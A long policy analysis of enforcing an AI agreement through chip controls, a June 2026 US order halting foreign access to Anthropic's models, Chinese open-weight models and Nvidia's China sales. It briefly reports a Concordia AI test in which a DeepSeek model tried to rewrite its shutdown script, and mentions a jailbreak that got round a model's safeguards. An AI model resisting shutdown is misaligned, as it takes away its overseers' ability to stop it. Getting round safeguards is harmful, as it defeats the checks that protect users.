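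The chips may move to China instead. Stan (2026) reports in *US moves to ‘close off indirect access’ as Nvidia B300s hit resale* that thousands of Nvidia's B300s went on sale after the rule, and that a dealer, GPU Mart, attributed the surge to it. One vendor in Shenzhen claimed to sell to Russians and Iranians as well. Nanos and colleagues report that data centre operators with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. Some of those chips will probably go to legitimate buyers, and a few weeks of sales can't show how many will reach China. Black-market prices had also risen before the rule, and Downing reported a price of $2.8 million for a rack of B300s.

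If many of the chips end up in China, the rule will have partly defeated its purpose. A provider can close a customer's account and an inspector can visit a data centre in Malaysia, but neither can do much about a server smuggled to Shenzhen. Parties to an AI agreement could reduce this risk by registering chips before restricting rentals, and by offering to buy back or relocate chips left without customers.

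## Access to hosted models: the US order on Anthropic's models in June 2026

A state outside an AI agreement could manage with few chips of its own if its companies could pay to use models hosted elsewhere. Parties to the agreement could refuse to sell them that access. The United States did something similar for eighteen days in June 2026, when it ordered the American company Anthropic to stop giving foreigners access to its two newest Claude models.

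### From the order to its withdrawal

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable 5 was for general use and had strong safeguards against helping with cyberattacks. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it, to defend computer systems.

Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence to export either model "to any destination worldwide" or to give any foreign person access, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). US export rules count people as foreign unless they are citizens or permanent residents. The order therefore covered people in the US on work visas as well as foreigners abroad, and it covered Anthropic's own foreign staff. Lutnick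 threatened criminal and civil penalties but did not say what the danger was. The law firm HSF Kramer reports that Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply.

Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models off for everyone, including Americans. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) puts the number of people affected in the hundreds of millions. The company's older models stayed available.

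On 26 June, Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos*. Fable 5 remained unavailable until the Commerce Department withdrew the order on 30 June and Anthropic restored the model worldwide the next day.

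### A disputed danger and a private letter

The order came after Amazon researchers reported a jailbreak (a way of prompting a model that gets round its safeguards). The law professor Alan Rozenshtein (2026) gives both sides' accounts in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*. David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, said the jailbreak made Fable 5 usable as a cyber weapon and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic said it had seen only a narrow jailbreak that turned up minor software flaws.

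Anthropic later tested other models on the same tasks, and several less capable ones found the same flaws. In one case Fable 5 had also written code showing how to exploit a flaw, and every model Anthropic tried could do that too, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7. If these results are right, the order denied foreigners something they could easily get elsewhere. But Anthropic ran the tests itself and had an interest in the result. S&P Global (2026) reports that Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told a House committee in July that the order rested on the government's own evaluation of the risks.

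The two sides settled the dispute with a new filter that Anthropic trained. It blocks the reported method in more than 99% of cases, though it also blocks more harmless coding requests than before. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable new models for testing.

The order took the form of an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence. The requirement applies immediately, without public consultation. BIS has often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* says that the instrument is not new but that the breadth of this order is unprecedented. Kessler said that such letters don't necessarily go through the review by other departments that licence applications get.

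Lutnick cited two legal grounds: a law that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and a regulation meant to keep American technology from the military intelligence services of certain countries, including China and Russia. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) accepts that the models' reported hacking abilities gave the government some reason to worry about those services. That worry much less clearly justified a licence requirement for a Canadian lawyer.

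### Does answering a question count as an export?

In an essay on the Harvard Law Review's website, Rozenshtein asks whether a provider has exported anything when a person abroad, or a foreigner in the United States, sends a prompt and receives a reply. Rozenshtein distinguishes three things the law might control, which lead to very different answers.

| What the law controls | Who would need a licence | Main difficulty |
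| --- | --- | --- |
| The weights | Foreigners who receive a copy, including the provider's own staff | Ordinary users never receive the weights |
| Dangerous output | Foreigners who receive a reply that helps them make or use a controlled item | Somebody has to judge the replies |
| Access to the model | Every foreign user | BIS has long treated use of a program over a network as outside its rules |

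The weights are the easiest to fit into existing law, because they are a technology that someone can send abroad. But a control on them would mainly have affected Anthropic's foreign researchers, and the company might have needed some of them to fix the jailbreak. BIS had also stopped enforcing, a year earlier, its only control specific to weights.

The argument about output starts from the legal definition of technology, which includes information needed to develop or use a controlled item. A model's reply might qualify if it supplied a missing part of a controlled hacking tool, but not if it had nothing to do with a controlled item. On this view, a provider could keep serving foreigners if its filters blocked qualifying replies well enough. The government could defend a complete ban only by showing that the filters did not work, and the two sides disagreed about whether they did. The letter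 also did not mention particular outputs or say which controlled items they would help with.

Lutnick's order controlled access to the models. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* considers this a strained reading of US export rules. Under those rules, giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States can count as exporting it to that person's home country, but only if the technology is "released", meaning revealed. Fable 5 users see the model's answers but not its weights, design or source code. BIS wrote in 2016 that merely potential access to technology is not a release.

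The government's best reply is probably that foreign developers can use a model's answers for distillation. The Harvard essay compares this with ordinary software. Engineers can sometimes recover a program's source code from the finished version, yet the rules still let an American company give the finished version to a foreign employee in the United States. This comparison is a good answer to the government for the French engineer in Ohio, but a weaker one for the engineer in Lyon, because sending a finished program abroad is an ordinary export. For users abroad, BIS's own 2009 opinion on cloud computing is the better argument.

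Sanctions law is another possible basis. The Treasury already uses it to ban some cloud services for Russia. But the statute does not allow controls on "informational materials", and a model's answers arguably fall into that category. Legion LegalTech, an American company with staff in Canada, made this argument when it sued on 23 June to overturn the order. The government withdrew the order a week later, and no court seems to have settled the question. The November 2026 rule didn't settle it either, because BIS (2026) describes that rule as dealing with remote access to chips and servers.

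Parties to an AI agreement could each pass a law forbidding their companies to serve customers in non-party states, which would avoid having to classify access as an export. The United States would probably need a new act of Congress to do this. The pending Remote Access Security Act might not be enough, since it covers remote access to items that BIS already controls, and it is unclear whether models are among those items.

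### A ban that works within hours

Anthropic cut off its users on the evening the letter arrived and restored general access a day after the order ended. A chip embargo takes effect more slowly and is harder to reverse, because a country that builds its own chip industry during the embargo will not close it afterward. Parties to the agreement could cut a state off from hosted models when it broke its promises and restore access when it joined, and both sides would notice the change immediately.

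They could not take back what users had already received. A company keeps the software that a model wrote for it last month, and a developer keeps any answers it has collected for distillation.

A short ban is also easy to wait out. Rozenshtein notes that the government, like Anthropic, wanted a quick settlement, because a long ban could have damaged confidence in the American AI industry. An outside state that expected parties to give in to their own companies after a few weeks would have little reason to change its policy.

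How much a ban hurts an outside state depends on which other models its companies can still use. Suppose the best hosted model is worth $100 million a year to them and the second best $90 million. If only the first provider cuts them off, they lose $10 million a year. If every provider in the party states cuts them off, and the best remaining model is worth $60 million, they lose $40 million. The June order was like the first case, because users could switch to an older Claude model or to OpenAI's GPT-5.5. A general ban would need only a few governments to take part, since American companies run most of the leading hosted models.

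### Telling insiders from outsiders

The order would have been hard to follow even with more notice, because Anthropic would have had to know both the location and the nationality of its users. Read literally, the order covered every foreigner in the United States and everyone outside the country, so even an American on holiday in Paris would have needed a licence.

An AI agreement could use a simpler test. Because it would aim to put pressure on states that had not joined, a provider could go by where a customer lives or where a company has its headquarters, and ignore nationality. A Chinese student in London would then keep access if the United Kingdom was a party. Internet addresses, payment cards and company registers roughly show where a customer is, although people can disguise their internet address or borrow a card.

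Many users never deal with the provider directly. If a shop in Texas runs its customer service on Fable 5, for example, Anthropic's customer is American, but the shopper asking about a delivery may be a Brazilian in Brazil. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* warns businesses that they might have to screen the people who use a restricted model through their internal tools, software agents and any other system that passes requests to it. This would be a new and expensive duty for an ordinary company. A treaty could limit the duty to large customers, much as the remote-access rule does not cover small rentals of chips.

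Even a small error rate would also affect many people. If a provider had 200 million users in party states and wrongly rejected 1% of them, 2 million people would lose access.

Anthropic has since built some screening, but not enough to comply with another order like this one. HSF Kramer reports that the company changed its privacy policy to let it collect data on citizenship and nationality, presumably because of the order. That motive is doubtful because Anthropic had updated the policy on 8 June, four days before the letter, according to Gizmodo's *Anthropic’s New ID Checks for Claude Won’t Save Fable 5*. The article also reports that an Anthropic engineer said the change had nothing to do with the two models and affected few users. Techzine notes that the policy also did not cover business customers.

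By August, Anthropic could also ask businesses to verify their identity by giving their legal name, address and registration number. But Anthropic's *Identity verification on Claude* describes checks for only "a few use cases", and individuals can pass with a driver's licence, which in most American states doesn't show citizenship. The business checks would be more useful to a treaty because they at least show where a company is registered. No leading provider seems to have announced nationality checks for all its users.

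### What allies learned from the cut-off

Most of the foreigners who lost access to Fable 5 lived in countries that the United States was not trying to punish. Citizens of Japan and the United Kingdom also lost access, although both countries are members of Pax Silica. The European Commission objected that such measures should not discriminate against partners, according to Bertuzzi (2026). Andrea Renda, of the Centre for European Policy Studies, told Fortune (2026) that the other six G7 governments were "quite annoyed and upset".

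Many European politicians took the order as a reason to spend more on technology of their own. Euronews (2026) quotes Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, calling it a "wake-up call". The French AI and Digital Council's *Dependence Day?* (2026) describes the order as a further step towards making such cut-offs normal, and recalls that Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela in 2019 to comply with an American order. Businesses had similar worries. Marc Warner, who runs the British AI company Faculty, told Fortune (2026) that many executives had been "very reluctant" to admit how exposed they were.

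The law professor Théodore Christakis rejects the idea that Washington used a "kill switch" against Europe. He seems right about the government's intentions, since the order applied to every country and Anthropic's American users lost access too. But a hospital in Lyon that depends on a hosted model still has to plan for losing it, whatever the reason.

The G7 leaders met in Evian, France, three days after the order, and several governments asked Lutnick for a "trusted partners" scheme that would give allies access to the most advanced American models (The Next Web, *G7 leaders weigh a ‘trusted partners’ route to America’s top AI models*). The partners could be countries or companies, according to The Nightly's *Donald Trump and G7 leaders discuss AI access deal for trusted allies*. French officials argued that withholding the models was itself dangerous, because allies needed them to protect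 power, water and health networks (Al Majalla, *The G7 grapples with the politics of AI access*).

The first list of trusted partners, on 26 June, contained only American organisations. On the same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*. Kessler told Congress in July that AI companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" if they did not cooperate with pre-release government reviews. Allies can therefore expect more such delays.

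Governments that lost access for eighteen days might accept real obligations under an AI agreement in return for a promise that nobody would cut them off without notice, a stated reason and a chance to object. The United States would have to give up some of its freedom to cut off access overnight, and it may be unwilling to do that if it thinks a model could help with cyberattacks. Without such a promise, these governments have good reason to pay for alternatives, and each alternative would make a later threat to withhold American models less effective.

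## Chinese open-weight models: restrictions on something anyone can download

A company that has lost access to a hosted American model, or fears losing it, can download a Chinese one instead, because Chinese developers publish the weights of many of their best models.

Officials can license a shipment of chips, and a provider can close a customer's account, but publishing a model involves no shipment or account. The developer puts a file on a public website and doesn't choose or know who downloads it. Companies in party and non-party states can download the same file on the same day, and the developer can later delete the original but not the copies. The US control on model weights didn't cover published models because, according to *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026), nobody can practically contain them after release.

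A developer could attach a licence that forbids use in certain countries. That might deter some large companies, but a court in a non-party state would have little reason to enforce it. DeepSeek publishes its models mainly under the permissive MIT licence, according to ChinaTechNews' *DeepSeek Isn't Ditching Open-Source AI* (2026).

### How good the models are and who uses them

In late 2026 the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, including Moonshot's Kimi K3, Z.ai's GLM-5.3 and DeepSeek's V4. They trail the best closed models by some months, though the size of the gap depends on which models are compared and on the task. About a year earlier, Epoch AI estimated a lag of roughly three months for open-weight models in general and seven for Chinese models. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, cites a joint American and British government assessment that rated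 the top Chinese models significantly behind in offensive hacking.

Many American companies use these models. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) lists Airbnb, DoorDash, Perplexity, the coding tool Cursor and the legal software company Harvey among them. The article, from July, also cites an analyst's figure that Chinese open models accounted for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many companies' models. Developers who use OpenRouter are already comparing models, so the share among all American businesses is probably lower.

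### Why parties would have to limit publication at home

If the parties to an AI agreement banned exports of advanced models to non-parties but let their own companies publish weights, non-parties could still download any model whose weights were published. The ban would stop only private transfers, so parties that wanted to close this gap would have to limit what their own developers publish.

A limit on publishing model weights can't affect only outsiders. Under the Montreal Protocol, a refrigerator maker in one party state could still buy CFCs from another, but a ban on publishing weights would also deny them to universities and small companies in every party state, even if no outsider had done anything wrong.

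They could share weights privately among vetted organisations in member states, but each new holder is another place from which the file can leak. If each holder has a 1% chance of leaking it in a given year, independently of the others, the chance of at least one leak is:

10 holders: 1 − 0.99¹⁰ ≈ 10%

200 holders: 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

Private sharing might therefore work for a few well-guarded laboratories, but not for the universities of thirty countries.

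### Keeping outsiders' models out

MIRI suggested that parties to an agreement refuse AI from states outside it. If China stayed outside and its companies kept publishing open-weight models, parties that followed this suggestion would also have to keep out weights that anyone can download.

The United States has taken some steps against Chinese models for its own reasons. According to MacCarthy, by July 2026 the Defense Department and other agencies had banned the models from government systems, two House committees were investigating their security risks, and the State Department had told embassies to warn other countries about the models. Some state attorneys general wanted Congress to ban them from all government devices. The analyst Paul Triolo listed ways an executive order could go further, including conditions on federal contractors, a ban in critical infrastructure and the use of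 emergency economic powers. MacCarthy expected a ban unless policy changed direction.

A ban for agencies and contractors is fairly easy to enforce, since auditors can ask what software they use. A general ban would be much harder to enforce, because a company that downloaded one of Alibaba's Qwen models last year can run it on its own servers without sending anything to China, and the model may be hard to recognise after some fine-tuning. Large companies with lawyers would probably obey, but many others would not.

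An import ban would also put little pressure on the outsider. Under the Montreal Protocol's bans, a refrigerator maker could lose paying customers, but a developer that gives its model away has few sales to lose. It would lose some indirect benefits, though. Webster mentions publicity, investors, staff and business for Chinese cloud companies.

MacCarthy doubts that Washington could persuade other governments to join a worldwide boycott of Chinese models like the one against Huawei's telecoms equipment, because the order against Anthropic showed that American models "might vanish overnight".

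MacCarthy would rather test the models. A neutral body would set safety standards covering the risks of cyberattacks, biological weapons and loss of human control, and authorised auditors would test both American and foreign models against them. Cloud providers and sites such as GitHub and Hugging Face, where developers share code and models, could carry foreign open models only if those models had passed.

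This is more practical than a ban, because most users get their weights from a small number of sites. Applying the same test to domestic and foreign models would also be easier to defend under trade law. But people could still download a failed model from a Chinese site or a file-sharing network, and those who meant to misuse it would be the most likely to do so. Fine-tuned versions are another difficulty, because an altered copy can be more dangerous than the original that passed, and many of the well over a million models on Hugging Face are altered copies of others.

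Auditors would have to test the downloadable weights themselves, because the filters that a hosted service puts around its model don't come with the download. ChinaTechNews reports that Concordia AI, which evaluates AI risks, tested whether a DeepSeek model would try to rewrite the script for shutting it down. The model tried 12% of the time with the provider's filters and 40% of the time without them.

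The hosting rule would be weak as a trade clause, though. A safe model from a non-party would satisfy it, so the model's developer would gain nothing if its government joined the agreement.

### Has China begun to close its best models?

The gap would shrink if Chinese companies stopped publishing their best models, and in July 2026 there were signs that Beijing might make them stop. Officials talked to Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting overseas access, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026). In the same month, MacCarthy wrote that China was moving towards requiring its most capable models to be closed.

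Events since then mostly suggest the opposite. On 17 July President Xi Jinping called for open source and openness, but also for security and control. Webster concluded in August that the government had not yet decided how to balance openness with security and control.

On 16 October the Chinese government proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. *China moves to curb tech exports, including AI, citing national security risks* (Chan, 2026) reports that the controls could restrict models with 2 trillion or more parameters (another name for weights) or with certain world-leading capabilities. Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen 3.8-Max are both above that size. The commerce ministry's plans for each way of supplying models suggest that this is not a move towards closed models. A ministry spokesperson explained these plans in *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), published by 央视新闻, the state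 broadcaster's news service.

| How a restricted model would reach foreign users | Proposed treatment |
| --- | --- |
| The developer publishes the weights | Automatic licence |
| The developer installs the model on its own cloud abroad | Automatic licence possible |
| The developer installs it on a foreign customer's servers | Export controls apply |
| Foreigners use it through a website, an app or another hosted service | Not covered |

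A developer could therefore find it easier to release a model to everyone than to supply it to one foreign bank. The ministry says it wants to support open-source development, and its controls would not cover technology that is already public. The proposal contains some outright bans, including one on AI that writes and alters malicious code. In the last row, the ministry takes the opposite position from the American order of June, which treated access for foreigners as an export.

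Companies must register exports of the listed technologies until the final rules take effect, according to the announcement from the commerce ministry, 商务部 (2026). This requirement has not stopped developers from publishing models. Z.ai had put GLM-5.3 online by 22 October, according to EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026). A day later, AsiaOne's *China's DeepSeek, MiniMax win approval for AI global use* (2026) reported state approval for DeepSeek and MiniMax. "Approval" may be too strong, since 财联社's *DeepSeek、MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* (2026) describes completed registrations. MiniMax's registration covers the open release of some recent and forthcoming models.

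Catherine Thorbecke argues in The Straits Times' *No, China isn't killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) that Beijing is making clear that it can shut off the flow of models, but is not doing so. That seems right, since the ministry now has a list of the important models and who is exporting them, and it could fairly easily replace automatic licences with case-by-case review. Public consultation closed on 15 November, and the final rules may differ from the draft.

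### DeepSeek's conditions for publishing weights

DeepSeek has gone further than the government proposed. On 3 December it published a policy that keeps its commitment to open weights but sets conditions for releasing those of its strongest models. The company will compare each new model with others on cyberattacks, chemical and biological hazards, harmful manipulation and loss of control. The table combines the accounts of ChinaTechNews and TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

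| The new model's capability in a risk area | Condition for publishing the weights |
| --- | --- |
| Below the strongest open-weight model | Standard procedures |
| Equal to or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Measures to reduce risk, tests without filters, and approval by an ethics committee |
| Equal to or above the leading closed models | The same committee's approval, and documented evidence of a safety margin below the company's red lines |

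A high rating in one area is enough to trigger the stricter conditions, which is sensible because a model that is weak at most things could still be unusually good at designing a pathogen. But DeepSeek relies on expert judgement instead of fixed numerical limits and has not promised to publish its full analysis, so outsiders will find it hard to tell whether it is following the policy.

The conditions also loosen whenever a competitor publishes a stronger model. Suppose DeepSeek holds back a model because it is better at hacking than any open one. If Z.ai then publishes one that is even better at hacking, DeepSeek's model falls into the lowest tier, and DeepSeek can release it under standard procedures. The least cautious developer would set the standard for the others unless the government or an agreement bound all of them.

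American chip controls may be adding to Chinese developers' incentive to publish their models' weights. Webster notes that these developers have too few chips and struggle to serve many users while training their next models. Publishing the weights lets users run the models on their own hardware. A developer with plenty of chips would have more reason to keep its best model closed and charge for access.

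### Do free models make chip bans pointless?

Denying chips to outsiders may look futile if they can download a model only months behind the best. *China's Open-Weight Challenge to U.S. AI Leadership* (Williams, 2026) similarly warns that America's bet on frontier models could be losing ground to a cheaper, open alternative.

But nobody can use the weights without hardware. In a compact format of 4 bits per weight, a model with 2 trillion weights fills 1,000 gigabytes. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so running the model takes at least 13 of them, which would cost about $400,000 at the price MIRI used. Webster says running the most capable models at full capacity can take millions of dollars' worth of hardware.

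Serving a whole country takes far more chips. Suppose, for illustration, that 16 H100s can serve 500 people at once, and a country has 10 million users, 2% of whom are active at any moment. It would need 400 such clusters, or 6,400 H100s, which would cost about $200 million. Software agents that work all day would require many more.

Open weights could even strengthen the threat to withhold chips. A state with no AI company of its own has little use for a large data centre unless it can get a good model to run there. Once it can download one, it has more to gain from the chips and from joining an agreement that supplies them.

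States outside the agreement would also need chips to train a successor to the models they download. A cluster of 16 H100s would take about 200 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, according to the formula in MIRI's draft. A state with few chips would depend on developers elsewhere to publish newer models.

Chip bans do much less to stop a small group from misusing a model, because a criminal gang, for example, would not need enough chips to serve 10 million users. MIRI's draft lets anyone keep up to 16 H100s without monitoring, and these have enough memory to hold a model with 2 trillion weights.

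Open models weaken a ban on hosted models more than a ban on chips. In the earlier example, a general ban cost an outside state $40 million a year by taking away a model worth $100 million. If the state's companies can download a model worth $85 million and run it for an extra $5 million, the ban costs the state only $20 million a year.

How much a lag of several months matters depends on the danger. If a closed model learns to find serious software flaws in January and open models catch up in July, software companies have six months to repair them, which is a useful head start against hackers. The lag helps little against a danger that nobody knows how to fix, and a treaty meant to prevent superintelligence would gain almost nothing from it.

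### The case for openness

Limits on publishing model weights would take away several benefits. Researchers need a model's weights to study its inner workings properly. DeepSeek argues that openness speeds up research, lets outsiders inspect how a model behaves, and lets security teams run a model locally. Businesses that use open models get cheaper AI and don't have to send confidential data to a foreign server.

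Poorer states can adapt an open model to their own languages without paying a foreign provider. Nobody can switch the model off either, which would appeal to any government that saw Anthropic's users lose access in June.

An agreement could preserve many of these benefits by restricting only the most capable models. The largest ones need hardware that few hospitals or universities in poor countries can afford anyway. Smaller models are more useful to them. Alibaba published one, Qwen4-35B, in early December, according to TechNode. In the same 4-bit format, its 35 billion weights take up less than 18 gigabytes and fit on one good graphics card. The restrictions would mostly hurt well-funded researchers and companies that compete with the leading developers. They would reduce competition somewhat, and parties might have to offer researchers supervised access instead.

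China is also offering access to technology as a benefit of joining the World AI Cooperation Organization, which it proposed in 2025. Its commerce ministry promised easier exports for cooperation among members. This is a mild version of a treaty's trade clause, but it gives members little that non-members lack as long as Chinese developers publish their best models for everyone.

### What the treaty proposals would do about publication

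MIRI's draft treaty addresses publication mainly by limiting training, so developers in party states would have no new frontier weights to publish. Models that are already public would stay in circulation. Under the certification proposal from Trager and colleagues, a national regulator could require developers to store weights securely as a condition of their licence. O'Keefe's club would try to keep high-risk models from non-members, which would be impossible if members let their companies publish them.

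A limit on publication would also need a rule for when an outsider publishes first. A fixed threshold would forbid the parties' own companies from publishing models no more dangerous than one anyone could already download. If the parties instead raised the threshold after each outside release, as DeepSeek's policy in effect does, a single developer in a non-party state could loosen the rules for every party. A fixed threshold seems better for the most serious dangers, because each additional release may be easier to use than the first or stronger in some area. For lesser dangers, parties could reasonably let the threshold rise.

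## Nvidia's sales to China: commercial losses and pressure to relax restrictions

Chinese developers are short of chips, and Nvidia has wanted to sell them more throughout the period of American controls. Under an AI agreement, companies like Nvidia would have to give up such sales for years, and governments would have to keep the restrictions in place when those companies complained.

### From the H20 to the H200

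Nvidia designed the H20 for China after the United States tightened its controls in October 2023. The chip's TPP is about 2,400, half the main threshold, but its fast memory makes it good at running finished models. In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell the H20 to China. In a quarterly filing, Nvidia (2026) reports a resulting $4.5 billion charge for chips and parts that it had made or ordered and no longer expected to sell.

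The lost sales were larger than the charge. According to Alpha Spread, an investor site, Nvidia reported on its earnings call that spring that it had sold $4.6 billion of H20s in the quarter, could not ship another $2.5 billion, and expected to lose $8 billion in sales in the next quarter. Without those lost sales, the next quarter's revenue would have been about 17% higher.

The Trump administration reversed its policy that summer and began granting licences. In August 2025, Nvidia and its American competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from the licensed sales. The arrangement was legally doubtful, since the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports. It also raised very little money, because Beijing discouraged purchases and Nvidia could not sell its stock of H20s even with licences.

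In December 2025, President Trump said he would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200 in return for a 25% payment (Reuters, 2025). The H200 does arithmetic as fast as the H100 and has more memory. Its TPP is nearly seven times that of the H20, which his administration had restricted eight months earlier.

The government collects the 25% as an import tariff. Nvidia's Taiwanese supplier makes the chips, Nvidia brings them into the United States for testing and pays the tariff, and the chips then leave for China. This route probably avoids the constitutional problem, since the government is taxing an import.

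### The conditions of January 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security wrote the new policy into its rules on 15 January 2026. To qualify for case-by-case review instead of a default refusal, a chip must already be on sale in the United States, have a TPP below 21,000, and exchange less than 6,500 gigabytes a second with its memory. The H200 qualifies, while Nvidia's newer B200, with a TPP of about 36,000, does not. The seller must also certify that the sale meets several conditions:

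- It will not delay any American order for the seller's advanced chips, or use factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- The total computing power of that model shipped to China and Macau will be no more than half of what the seller has shipped to American customers since the model went on sale.
- An independent laboratory based in the United States will test a sample from each shipment there, to confirm that the chips are no more powerful than the licence allows.
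- The buyer has physical security, will not put the chips to military use, and screens anyone who rents them. It must also name remote customers from China, Russia and six other places.

The volume limit is less restrictive than it appears for an older chip, because it counts past American purchases. If American customers have bought a million H200s since 2024, Nvidia may send 500,000 to China, even if Americans have stopped buying the model. The supply condition is stricter as written but hard to check, because only the seller and its manufacturers know what else they could have made.

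Buyers that rent out chips also need BIS's permission to transfer model weights trained on those chips to anyone the licence does not name. Read literally, this rule could stop a cloud company such as Alibaba from publishing a model it had trained on H200s.

The easier review covers only exports from the United States to users in China and Macau. Officials still refuse applications by default if a Chinese company wants the chips for a data centre elsewhere, or if a seller wants to ship directly from Taiwan. Every H200 sold under the policy must therefore pass through American customs, where the government can collect its tariff.

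### What Chinese companies received

Nvidia had planned to ship 40,000 to 80,000 H200 chips to China by mid-February, according to The Standard's *Nvidia aims to begin H200 chip shipments to China by mid February*. But on 24 February a Commerce Department official told Congress that Nvidia had not sold any there (Bloomberg Government's *Nvidia Has Sold Zero H200s to China, Top US Export Enforcer Says* (2026)). By May, US officials had approved about ten buyers, including Alibaba, Tencent, ByteDance and JD.com, but no chips had shipped (TechRepublic's *US Approves Nvidia H200 Sales to China, But Shipments Remain Stalled* (2026)). The Standard reports that each buyer could purchase up to 75,000 chips, which would allow about 750,000 in total.

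Deliveries had begun on a very small scale by mid-July, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026), and then grew. On 17 November, Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company had sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the latest quarter but was no longer shipping them. Kress gave no reason and did not say whether the halt was permanent.

| Quarter ending | Main chip licensed or sold for China | Sales to China | Nvidia's total revenue | China's share |
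| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| April 2025 | H20 | $4.6bn | $44.1bn | 10% |
| July 2025 | H20 | None | $46.7bn | 0% |
| July 2026 | H200 | Less than $0.9bn | $96.2bn | Less than 1% |
| October 2026 | H200 | $2.4bn | $115.8bn | 2% |

The zero for July 2025 comes from Fortune (2025), and the other rows come from Nvidia's own figures. The table leaves out smuggled chips and sales to foreign data centres that rent to Chinese companies.

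The number of chips delivered is less certain. Ya Libnan's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026), a Reuters report, says several large internet companies each received about 10,000. Another 600,000 were reportedly waiting in Hong Kong because Beijing had not approved large-scale imports. At $30,000 each, roughly what MIRI assumed for an H100, they would be worth $18 billion, more than seven times the quarter's reported sales. Nvidia also describes its licences as covering "small amounts". Either the Hong Kong figure is too high, or most of those chips do not appear in Nvidia's sales to China.

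### The argument for selling

Nvidia makes three arguments for relaxing the restrictions. Sales to China help pay for the research that keeps American chips ahead. Customers that Nvidia has to turn away will buy from Chinese competitors, which can use the money to improve their products. Chinese developers who build on American chips remain dependent on them, and those who switch may never come back.

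In the spring of 2025, Nvidia expected to lose $8 billion of H20 sales in one quarter. At its usual margin, those sales would have brought in more than $5 billion after production costs, which exceeds the company's entire research budget of $4.3 billion for that quarter. That August, Jensen Huang, then its chief executive, estimated that the Chinese market could be worth $50 billion to Nvidia in 2025.

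In the quarter to July 2026, Nvidia sold China almost nothing for data centres, yet it spent $7.1 billion on research, 64% more than a year earlier. It also spent $19.7 billion buying back its own shares, so it was not short of money for research. The argument that lost sales to China reduce research spending would be stronger for a smaller chip maker, or for Nvidia if demand elsewhere fell.

Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, said in May 2025 that the company's share of the Chinese market had fallen from 95% to 50% in four years. By October he put it at zero. DIGITIMES estimates that Huawei now has more than half of the market. Nvidia told investors in August 2026 that its exclusion from China had helped competitors attract more customers and developers, which could help them challenge Nvidia worldwide.

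American controls were only part of the reason for Nvidia's lost sales in China, since the Chinese government kept it from selling chips that Washington had licensed. Additional customers also may not help Huawei much in the short run, since it can already sell all the chips it has the memory to make. More orders would give it money and useful feedback, but not the memory or lithography machines it lacks.

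The argument that sales keep outside states dependent on the parties' chips matters most for a treaty. Programmers who write for Nvidia's chips use its software, CUDA, so moving to another company's chips takes time and money. If nobody in an outside state uses the parties' chips, the parties have little left to withhold. Huang told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in April 2026 that conceding the market was "a disservice to our country", according to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026).

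But a buyer's dependence gives a supplier influence only if the supplier is prepared to stop selling, and each year of sales leaves the buyer with more chips that keep working after a cut-off. A buyer can also see the danger and limit its purchases, as China has done. Selling a few chips to keep developers on CUDA might be a reasonable compromise, but keeping them there is a weak reason for selling 750,000.

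### The argument for withholding

Opponents of the sales reply that the controls exist to deny China compute. The full 750,000 H200s would have added more than a quarter to China's total compute, as estimated by ChinaTalk, and come close to Huawei's expected output for 2026. A single buyer with its full allocation of 75,000 could perform more than 10²⁶ operations in about 16 days, according to the formula in MIRI's draft treaty.

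They also argue that chips are scarce, so each one sold to China leaves one fewer for other buyers. There is good evidence of a general shortage. Nvidia doubled its revenue in the year to October 2026 with hardly any Chinese sales. It has also told customers that servers will cost over 15% more from early 2027, according to TNW (2026). The price rise suggests that buyers are competing for them.

The H200 is a partial exception. Nvidia took a $0.4 billion charge in the first half of its 2027 financial year (February to July 2026) because it had more H200s and related orders than it expected to sell. Most other customers wanted newer chips, so selling this surplus to China would have left few other buyers without chips they wanted. However, making more H200s takes factory capacity and memory that could go into newer chips. Nvidia told Chinese clients before the first shipments that it planned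 to add H200 production.

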